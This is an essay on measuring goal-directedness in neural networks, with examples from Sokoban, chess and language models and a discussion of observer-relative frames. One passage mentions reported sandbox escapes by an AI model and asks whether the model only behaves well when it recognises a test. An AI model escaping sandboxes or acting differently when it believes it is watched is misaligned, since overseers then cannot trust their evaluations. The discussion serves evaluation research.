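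Bush and colleagues chose the two facts before they looked, because they expected a network of this design to plan square by square. If it had planned in some other form, they might have found nothing. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out part of the planning mechanism in a Sokoban network. Particular channels of its memory represent pushing a box in particular directions. The connections between channels extend a chain of pushes forward from each box and backward from each target, while obstacles add negative values. If the goal has a location in this network, it may be in the connections that start chains at the targets, since this account doesn't require a separate state that represents "boxes on targets".

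Looking inside a network can also correct a mistaken impression of its behaviour. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) found a plan inside a network that predicts its actions about 50 steps ahead. They also found that the network often walks in circles at the start of a level. Circling gives the network more time to compute, and training encourages it. Someone who saw only the moves would probably think they were wasted, and a triangle going in circles was overwhelming evidence of a device for the observer built by Orseau and colleagues.

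Researchers who read the winning move in the intermediate layers of the chess network Leela would often be wrong about what it will play. Sandmann and colleagues traced this mismatch to a preference for safe play that grows stronger in the late layers. When they steered the network against that preference, it found the winning move in 71.7% of the puzzles it had been getting wrong. They also showed that the network's training target would have put almost all its weight on the winning move in these positions. The training target therefore did not favor safe play here, though safe play is presumably a good habit in most games. Anyone who infers a goal from this network has to decide whether that goal includes the preference for safe play.

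### Sparse and dense rewards

Xu and Rivera measure how much more likely a policy is to come from optimising a random reward function than from being drawn at random, so they don't need a candidate goal. Nobody can go through every reward function, so they estimate this ratio by training a classifier to tell apart equal numbers of policies produced in the two ways. If the classifier gives a policy a probability *P* of having come from optimising a reward function, the policy's score is *P* ÷ (1 − *P*). For example, a probability of 0.8 gives a score of 4.

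They also compare policies for sparse rewards, which are almost zero in most situations, with policies for dense rewards, which vary everywhere. A system with a sparse reward often has to act for the sake of something many steps away, and a sparse reward is simpler to describe. They therefore treat a policy that looks like the product of a sparse reward as more goal-directed. They tried the idea in three settings:

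- In random environments with ten states, a classifier could tell optimised policies from random ones, mostly because optimised policies are less inclined to stay where they are. It couldn't reliably tell sparse from dense.
- In a simple taxi game, classifiers did learn to separate 50 policies trained on sparse rewards from 50 trained on dense ones. Their ratings of other policies were inconclusive. When the researchers changed 70 to 80 actions in each policy so that the taxi got stuck in loops, the ratings stayed about the same.
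- They fine-tuned copies of Meta's language model LLaMA-2-7B on mathematics problems, and calculated the loss from one random token of each text, from ten, or from all of them. A classifier trained on the activations of some copies put copies fine-tuned on a different set of problems in the right order, from sparsest to densest.

The last result is the most encouraging, but it comes from the setting that least resembles the original definition. Calculating the loss from a single token mainly gives the model less to learn from each text, rather than rewarding it for reaching a distant outcome, so the classifier may be detecting how much fine-tuning has changed the model. Xu and Rivera worried about a similar confusion in the taxi game. Spoiling the taxi policies also didn't lower their ratings, as it should have if the classifiers had been measuring anything like the coherent pursuit of a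 goal. The method avoids naming a goal only by assuming which rewards are likely and that sparse rewards produce goal-directed systems.

### Looking for a task in the raw weights

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that anyone can find goals inside networks. They trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two tasks. Both tasks involved sorting points into two groups, but the points came from different distributions. They then used linear and nonlinear classifiers to predict which task each network had learned from its raw weights. Once there were enough networks for a fair test, neither kind of classifier did better than chance. They conclude that goals aren't directly encoded, because networks can achieve the same thing in so many ways.

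The weights may still contain the information in a form that the classifier couldn't use. Take a tiny network that multiplies its input by one weight and then by another. Suppose one task requires a positive result for positive inputs, and the other a negative one:

| First weight | Second weight | Product | Task learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 6 | Positive |
| −2 | −3 | 6 | Positive |
| 2 | −3 | −6 | Negative |
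| −2 | 3 | −6 | Negative |

No linear combination of the two weights separates the tasks, so a linear classifier must fail. The product of the weights, which the network computes, identifies the task every time. A non-linear classifier could learn to multiply, but with many weights it might need far more than 1,000 examples. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge that the classifier's limitations may explain the result.

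A simple test would be to run each network on points from both tasks. If it sorts only one set correctly, its weights do determine which task it learned, and the classifier failed to detect this. If it sorts both sets correctly, it solves both tasks, and no method could tell which one it was trained on. Studies of activations have an advantage here because they measure how each network responds to familiar inputs. Bush and colleagues could also check their probes against what the network did next.

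It is also doubtful that sorting points is a goal. These networks don't act on anything, and their labels don't change the points. Hubinger and colleagues deny that image classifiers are, in general, optimisers, and Kenton and colleagues would look for a policy that would change if its actions had different consequences. One could treat each label as an action and a correct label as the desired outcome, but then any program that gives correct answers has a goal. If the experiment had succeeded, it would have shown that researchers can read a network's training task from its weights, but not that they can read what the network is trying to bring about.

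Rajcic and Søgaard have a better argument, which uses the example of a mouse that learns to look for cheese but is aware only of looking for something yellow. They argue that the mouse's goal is partly outside its head, because the world determines that the yellow thing is cheese. A probe would detect "yellow" but not "cheese". But "yellow" may be more useful for predicting the mouse's behavior, since it suggests what the mouse will do when it meets a lemon. They also cite research in which mouse brains tracked progress through a task without necessarily representing the goal. This suggests that researchers who look only for a stored goal may be looking for the wrong thing.

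### From the test to other situations

Evaluators usually want to know how a system will behave after the test. Everitt and colleagues found their models ranked in roughly the same order of goal-directedness across all four tasks, and also when a tower kept falling and the models had to decide whether to rebuild it. They take this as a sign that goal-directedness is a fairly stable property of a model. But every task involved stacking or measuring blocks, and they say establishing this would ideally take hundreds of tasks in dozens of domains.

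Results vary even within a single game. Cruz found that how Leela looks ahead depends heavily on the position, and Sandmann and colleagues found that 87% of the winning moves it abandons belong to lines that involve a sacrifice. The results for Sokoban networks are more reassuring. The network that Bush and colleagues studied still made plans in levels with extra boxes, and the one that Taufeeque and colleagues studied could be extended to much larger puzzles than those it was trained on.

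An overall score also depends on the mix of tasks. Suppose a model uses its abilities fully when it builds something and only half when it gathers information. It averages 0.75 on a test with equal numbers of both tasks. If nine tenths of its work after release is gathering information, it averages 0.55 on that work, even though the model hasn't changed.

Reweighting the tasks would correct this unless the model behaves differently because it is being tested. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, reports that in controlled tests Claude Mythos 5.2 is less likely than before to break out of a sandbox, a closed environment for running programs safely.

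A result like this could mean that a model has become less willing to leave sandboxes, or better at recognising sandbox tests. These explanations correspond to two goals, respecting the boundary and appearing to respect it, which predict the same behaviour as long as the model thinks someone is checking. A remark from the model that it might be in a test wouldn't alone favour the second explanation, because a model that would behave well anyway can also notice a test.

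Evaluators could compare runs in which a model says it suspects a test with runs in which it doesn't, but there may be too few runs of the second kind. Suppose a model voices suspicion in 95% of runs and leaves the sandbox in 2% of the rest. Out of 1,000 runs, only 50 would have no voiced suspicion, and these would include about one escape, too few to tell whether suspicion makes a difference. A model may also suspect a test without mentioning it.

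A more direct experiment would vary only the clues that make a scenario look like a test, much as an experimenter moves the cheese to find out what the mouse is after. The evaluators would have to know which clues the model detects.

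## Can a measure of goal-directedness be observer-independent, and should it be?

Everyone who has measured goal-directedness in a neural network has first had to choose something, such as a goal, a set of tasks or the facts to probe for. Abel and colleagues argue that no method can avoid such choices, because agency itself can't be measured without them.

### The argument from four conditions

Abel and colleagues take their conditions for agency largely from Barandiaran and colleagues, and reason as follows:

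1. A system has agency only if it has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts what it does to that goal.
2. Nobody can judge whether a system meets any of these conditions without a prior commitment, for instance about where the boundary runs.
3. The choice of commitment is arbitrary.
4. Whether a system has agency therefore depends on the commitments, which together make up a frame.

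They support the second premise one condition at a time. For boundaries, they use an example from Nan Jiang's work on reinforcement learning, in which a learning program processes its observations with a neural network. An observer can count the whole network and its random number generator as the agent, or only the network's last few layers. Jiang showed that this choice can change which policy is best.

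Moving the boundary between an agent and its environment can change whether the agent's policy is the only optimal one for some goal. Suppose the mouse that goes toward the cheese 80% of the time does so by drawing a random number and going the wrong way if the number is low. If the random number generator is inside the boundary, the mouse's policy is random, so by the theorem of McGregor and colleagues it isn't the only optimal policy for any goal. If the generator is outside, the number is something else the mouse observes, so the mouse's policy is deterministic and is the only optimal policy for some goal.

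Abel and colleagues illustrate the source of action by contrasting a bird flapping its wings with a wall that a wrecking ball knocks down. Falling over could be called the wall's action, but the energy came from the ball and its operator. To make the distinction exact, they use Kenton and colleagues' causal method, whose results depend on which variables the modeller includes.

Every system with outputs pursues some goal under some description. For example, a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees perfectly fits the goal of setting it to 20 degrees. An observer therefore needs a principle for separating meaningful goals from trivial ones, such as preferring simple goals or asking, as Dennett does, whether the goal helps explain the system.

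Lotfi Zadeh wrote in 1963 that every system is adaptive with respect to something. For example, the chess network of Ruoss and colleagues adapts to every new position if any change of output counts as adaptation, but it never adapts if adaptation means responding differently to the same input.

Abel and colleagues leave a formal definition of frames, a proof of their claim and a rule for choosing among frames to future work.

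### Several workable frames, but not an arbitrary choice

A quantity can require a frame without changing from one frame to another. A train passenger has a speed only relative to something else, but people on the train and on the platform will agree about whether the passenger reaches the dining car before the train reaches the station. To show that agency varies, one has to find a system that counts as an agent in one frame but not in another. Abel and colleagues claim that changing the frame can reverse the verdict about the source of action in some cases and about adaptation for many systems, so their argument doesn't show that every verdict about agency varies.

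Observers can also disagree about each condition for agency and still agree about whether a system is an agent, because agency requires all the conditions together. For example, if an observer counts a hill as part of the same system as a rock rolling down it, the system produces its own motion, but there are no bumps outside it to respond to. If the observer counts only the rock, it responds to the bumps, but gravity and the slope are pushing it. The rock can meet each condition in some frame without being an agent in any.

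The third premise seems the weakest. The system may not determine the frame, but observers can have good reasons for preferring one. For example, London's population depends on where one draws the city's boundary and who counts as a resident. Several boundaries are workable, but one that included Edinburgh would be a bad choice for almost any purpose.

Observers can also improve a frame by studying the system. *What Is a Macrostate?*, a paper on statistical physics, describes observers who start with the variables they can measure and care about, then postulate others and build instruments to detect them. If the cheese is on each side equally often, someone who records only which way the 80% mouse turns can predict its turns no better than chance, with an average log loss of 0.69 nats. Recording where the cheese is as well reduces the loss to 0.50 nats, but adding the day of the week doesn't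 reduce it further. The mouse's behaviour gives the observer a reason to keep the cheese's location as a variable and drop the day.

Some verdicts may hold in every reasonable frame. These are the MEG scores of four mice that can see the cheese, with three different sets of target variables:

| Mouse | Target: getting the cheese | Target: the side it ends up on | Targets: that side and the cheese's location |
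|---|---|---|---|
| Always goes toward the cheese | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Goes toward the cheese 80% of the time | 0.19 | 0 | 0.19 |
| Always turns right | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Turns at random | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The random mouse scores zero whatever the targets are, so all observers who describe its actions as "left" and "right" can agree that these actions show no sign of a goal. These observers can't all agree on how to rank the other mice, because the clockwork mouse comes last if the target is getting the cheese and first if the target is the side it ends up on.

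Taking each mouse's highest score over all possible targets would remove the observer's choice of targets, but the result, shown in the last column, measures only how regular the mouse's behaviour is. The lowest score would be zero for every mouse, since there is always something it can't affect, such as the weather. Observers could instead agree to count only things the mouse can affect, excluding its own movements. The cheese-seekers would then rank above the clockwork mouse, but the observers would have to defend those restrictions.

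### Velocity, entropy and description length

Many quantities in physics are relative and still exact. If a passenger walks forward at 1 metre per second on a train moving at 30, the passenger's velocity is 1 relative to the train and 31 relative to the ground. Anyone who knows one of these numbers and the train's velocity can calculate the other.

No rule converts a goal-directedness score in one frame into the score in another. The clockwork mouse and the random mouse both score zero for getting the cheese, but for the side they end up on, the clockwork mouse scores 0.69 and the random mouse scores zero. Someone who knows a mouse's score for cheese and exactly how the two frames are related still can't calculate its score for position without knowing its policy.

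An observer's statement of a goal can sometimes be converted from one form to another. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) compares two traditions. Economists describe an agent as maximising expected utility, while some neuroscientists describe it as having a probability distribution over what it would like to observe and acting to make its observations unsurprising. Taking the logarithm of each probability turns the distribution into a utility function. If a mouse's distribution gives 0.8 to cheese and 0.2 to no cheese, the utilities are −0.22 and −1.61. Only the difference of 1.39 matters, because preferences determine a utility function only up to the choice of zero and unit, as John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved. The conversion is incomplete, because the neuroscientists' agent also values information for its own sake.

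This is like converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, and it works only if both observers describe the same variables. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) covers a harder case, in which two observers make identical predictions about some data but explain them by different hidden variables. It gives conditions that guarantee one observer's hidden variables are a function of the other's. Roughly, a hidden variable has to account for everything that separate parts of the data have in common, and each part has to be enough to reveal it. If the conditions hold only approximately, the result still holds approximately.

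A goal might meet these conditions. Suppose a mouse finds cheese in thousands of mazes. If wanting cheese explains everything those runs have in common, and any hundred runs are enough to show that the mouse wants cheese, a second observer who predicts the same runs should have some concept that translates into "wants cheese". But the theorem assumes that both observers have the same data, so it doesn't apply if one records the cheese and the other only the mouse's position. It also doesn't settle which description is correct, because "wants cheese and chooses well" translates perfectly into "hates cheese and always chooses badly".

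Entropy in physics is probably the closest comparison. *Yet another resolution of the Gibbs paradox* argues that entropy belongs to our description of a system, since different choices of large-scale variables give the same system different entropies. Suppose a partition divides a box, with 50 molecules of one gas on the left and 50 of another on the right. When the partition is removed, an observer who can tell the gases apart finds that the entropy rises by about 100 bits, because each molecule could now be in either half, while an observer who can't finds almost no change. Neither is wrong, and neither can calculate the other's number without knowing more about what is in the box.

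Some physicists have concluded that entropy is subjective. *What Is a Macrostate?* objects that this absurdly implies an ice cube would melt when somebody became ignorant enough about it. The philosopher Wayne Myrvold examines the view, which he traces to James Clerk Maxwell, that heat, work and entropy are relative to our means of gathering information about physical systems and manipulating them. *Is thermodynamics subjective* similarly concludes that thermodynamics is relative to resources but not subjective. When two gases mix, for example, an observer can extract work only with a membrane that lets just one of them through, whatever the observer believes.

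One can think of goal-directedness in the same way. An observer's resources might include a map of the maze, a fast computer and the ability to move the cheese. Given those resources, there is a fact about how well the observer can predict the mouse.

A relative quantity can have a limit that is the same for every observer. Adlam (2023), in *Are Entropy Bounds Epistemic?*, discusses the argument that no observer can assign a system more entropy than its total number of degrees of freedom allows, so a limit that held for all observers would reflect something about the system itself. The last column of the mouse table is a limit of this kind, since no goal can give a mouse a higher score than the regularity of its turns allows. But that limit measures how predictable the mouse is, so we can't learn from it what the mouse wants.

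Description length also depends on the observer, but changing the programming language changes it by no more than a constant. Leike and Hutter show that no comparable guarantee holds for Legg–Hutter intelligence, a well-known measure of success in achieving goals. A policy's score is the average reward it would get over all computable environments, weighted by a universal prior. Suppose one environment gives a reward of 1 forever if the first action is A, and 0 forever if it is B. If that environment has a weight of 0.999, every policy that begins with A scores above 0.999 and every policy that begins with B scores below 0.001. Swapping A and B in the environment reverses the ranking. With some universal priors, a policy of doing nothing scores almost as high as possible. Observing the policies for longer wouldn't make observers with different priors agree, because they already know the policies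 completely and disagree only about the weights. Anyone who averages a goal-directedness score over test situations also has to choose weights, though usually from a much less extreme range.

### A fit between a model and a system

Nina Rajcic and Anders Søgaard argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that a goal-directedness score measures only how well a formal model fits a system. They think researchers who adopt Dennett's view should accept this, because that view allows several interpretations of one system to be equally valid if each predicts successfully. Treating the score as a measurement of some hidden property returns those researchers to the realism they had given up.

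One of their reasons is that a goal can always be made more specific. A mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. It might or might not go to cheese it could eat only later. A tennis player may want to win, or to win by a certain margin. Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that anyone can distinguish a goal from a narrower version of it without precise definitions, which are hard to supply outside toy examples.

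Their other two reasons, which also make them doubt probes, are that very different mechanisms can pursue the same goal and that a goal depends partly on the outside world.

Only the first of these problems clearly involves the observer. Temperature also has different physical bases in a gas and in a magnet, which makes it hard to measure by looking for one kind of microscopic motion but doesn't make it subjective. Similarly, whether a key opens a door depends on the lock as well as the key, but not on the observer.

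The problem of ever finer goals is more serious, because someone has to decide which differences matter. An experimenter can find out whether a mouse wants cheese in general or only cheddar by offering it brie, and can run a similar test for any other pair of goals that predict different behaviour. But nobody can test every pair, so the evidence can support the claim that the mouse wants cheese in general rather than only cheddar much better than it can support a complete description of what the mouse wants.

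Once someone has specified the model, how well it fits is a fact about the system, so it is also misleading to say that a score shows *only* a fit. Biehl and Virgo make a similar point about their own approach, in which anyone with a model of a machine and a stated decision problem can in principle check whether the machine counts as solving it. MEG is a counterexample to Rajcic and Søgaard's claim that researchers who look for intentional behaviour will of course find it, since the random mouse scores zero for every goal.

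Rajcic and Søgaard propose putting AI systems into realistic simulated environments with other agents and observing how goal-directed behaviour arises and develops as conditions change. Researchers could study how persistent a system is or how it responds to norms, without assuming that it has intentions. Rajcic and Søgaard prefer this to reading a model's reasoning logs, because people who annotate logs can only imagine the harm a system might do. They accept that a simulation is informative only if it resembles real use, and that the ways people use AI keep changing.

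Simulation would help an evaluator find out whether a system will delete files in certain circumstances, since that question isn't about goals. Answers to questions about goals would still depend on the observer. For example, to measure persistence, someone has to specify what the system is persisting in. If the cheese is moved, a clockwork mouse persists in turning right but not in approaching the cheese.

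One reply to Rajcic and Søgaard is that a measure can be useful even if it depends on assumptions about goals. They are open to this if researchers state the assumptions prominently and use the measure only where appropriate. MacDermott and colleagues already do much of this by naming their candidate goals or target variables.

### If the best explanation needs goals

Christian List's *Can AI systems have free will?* (2024) offers realists about agency a way to use Dennett's test. For Dennett, a system is an agent if the intentional stance predicts its behaviour well enough. List suggests treating the stance's success as *evidence* that the system is really an agent, much as a driving licence is evidence that someone can drive, though being able to drive doesn't consist in having a licence. Physicists believe in gravity because explanations that include it work, and we may have the same sort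 of reason to believe in agents. If social scientists couldn't appeal to beliefs and goals, they would have to explain votes and purchases the way physicists explain the movements of air molecules.

List uses a two-part test to explain how a goal can be a cause in a system made entirely of mechanisms. A state makes the difference to an action if the action wouldn't have happened without the state, and would still have happened with it in other similar circumstances. Suppose a hungry mouse runs to some cheese. If it hadn't wanted food, it would have stayed where it was. If it had wanted food but one neuron had fired slightly later, it would still have gone. Its desire for food passes both parts of the test. The exact state of its brain fails the first part, because the mouse would have done the same thing in many slightly different states. Dennett's Martians would miss that the desire made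 the difference if they predicted the mouse only from its exact state.

For a realist about goals, a measure of goal-directedness can be mistaken. The mouse asleep beside the cheese gets a MEG score of 0.41 nats because it reliably fails to reach the cheese. A realist can say this score is wrong and look for a better measure, but someone who thinks goals are nothing more than what the measure detects has no such reason to reject it.

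The observer still has a part in List's account, because which cause makes the difference depends on which outcome someone asks about. If they ask why one of the mouse's whiskers twitched at a particular moment, the timing of one neuron may matter more than hunger. List also notes that a good explanation usually explains why one thing happened instead of another. "It wants cheese" explains why the mouse went to the cheese instead of the lemon, but not why it took the left-hand path when both paths led to the cheese.

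List's argument also gives us more reason to believe that a system has goals than that it has any particular goal. Even if we can't explain a mouse's behavior without goals, both "likes cheese and chooses well" and "hates cheese and chooses badly" would explain it. The argument is weaker where explanations without goals work just as well, so it supports realism about human goals more strongly than realism about a thermostat's. List thinks we already have good reason to view many AI systems as agents, because describing only their low-level algorithms wouldn't capture what they can do.

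### Comparing systems under a shared standard

Whether a measure *should* be independent of the observer depends on what it is for. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) argues that people who judge agency by behaviour alone may mistake mimicry for agency, and then wrongly hold a system responsible for its actions or give it moral consideration. For questions like these, a measure that depends on the observer's abilities seems unacceptable, because a system's moral standing shouldn't change with the computing power of the person judging it.

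Evaluators who only want to compare systems can accept a good deal of relativity, as long as they all use the same frame. Levine discusses the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do the tasks that an AI system completes about half the time. The time horizon tracks agency without defining a goal. On a set of software tasks, it has doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, and faster recently. If the skilled people had taken twice as long over every task, every time horizon would be twice as long, but the order of the systems and the doubling time would be the same, so this kind of relativity is harmless.

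Dependence on the observer is no longer harmless when a different frame would change the ranking. If the slower people had taken twice as long on only some of the tasks, a system that was good at those tasks might have ranked above another. The cheese-seeking and clockwork mice swap places when the observer changes the target.

This lets anyone with an interest in the result manipulate it. For example, a developer who wants a system to look harmless could choose the target variables after the tests and report a low score for something the system has no tendency to pursue. Evaluators can prevent this by publishing the variables, the baseline and the mix of situations before the tests. They can also calculate the scores in several reasonable frames. If one system ranks above another in all of them, the comparison doesn't depend on which of those frames they choose.

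### Predicting behaviour in new situations

Evaluators who only need to predict behavior can ignore the difference between descriptions that give the same predictions, such as liking cheese and hating it but always choosing wrongly. The choice of units for utility is harmless because it doesn't change the predictions either.

Descriptions that agree only on the cases seen so far can make different predictions about new ones. Hubinger and colleagues describe an agent trained in mazes where every door was red. If it next encounters a blue door and a red wall, an evaluator who says that it wants doors and one who says that it wants red things can't both be right. They can't settle this by agreeing on a convention, as they could if they were only comparing systems, because some choices of candidate goals predict the agent's later behavior better than others.

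The evaluator therefore needs more than a high score in past tests; they also need a reason to think that the same goal will keep predicting the system's behaviour. Levine points out that two networks with equally low training error can behave differently on unfamiliar inputs, depending on which algorithm training produced. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* lists perfect generalisation to new environments among the assumptions under which behaviour can identify a goal. But the evaluator is often trying to find out whether the system generalises as expected.

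The best evidence comes from testing the system in situations where the rival goals would lead to different behaviour, for example with a blue door. If the situation of interest is too dangerous to try, such as giving a system control of something important, evaluators have to rely on safer situations that distinguish the same goals and on what they can learn about the system's internal workings. They still have to choose variables and candidate goals, but the system's later behaviour can show that they chose badly.

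### Judging systems that out-plan their observers

A measure that depends on the observer's planning ability can err in a dangerous direction, by scoring a more capable system below a weaker one. Suppose that each decision has two options, one better than the other, and that a system always picks the better one. An observer calculates the system's MEG score using their own analysis, which identifies the better option 80% of the time. The system therefore agrees with the analysis in only 80% of decisions and scores 0.19 nats, the same as the mouse that makes a mistake one time in five. A weaker system that shared all the observer's mistakes would get the maximum score of 0.69 nats.

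An observer who identifies the better option only 60% of the time would give a system that always chooses it a score of 0.02. The more capable the system is relative to its observer, the more random its behaviour looks to that observer. An evaluator who judged safety by a threshold on this score could pass the most capable systems only because the observer failed to recognise that their choices were good.

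The observer can avoid this by judging outcomes instead of moves, as the visitor to the maze does. A system might reach a certain result in 95 of 100 varied situations when the observer would have expected it in only 10 if nothing were steering toward it. Forecasting a 95% success rate would then gain about 2.9 bits per situation over forecasting 10%. This method works only if the observer has thought of the right goal and recognises the result when it comes. It may also give little warning if the system's plan takes years to produce a result.

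The observer could also be a more capable AI system. This narrows the gap in planning ability, but people then have to decide whether to trust an analysis they may not be able to check.

Evaluators can make the remaining relativity less harmful by stating what resources the observer had, as physicists can for entropy. For example, others can check the claim that an observer with a particular chess engine found no sign of a particular goal. Rajcic and Søgaard warn in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that "absence of measurement isn't evidence of absence", and this applies especially when the system plans better than the observer.

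Repeating the calculation with more accurate observers would give some evidence about which explanation of a low score is right. As the observer's accuracy rises from 60% to 80% and then 90%, the faultless system's score rises from 0.02 to 0.19 and then 0.37, while the score of a system that chooses at random stays at zero.
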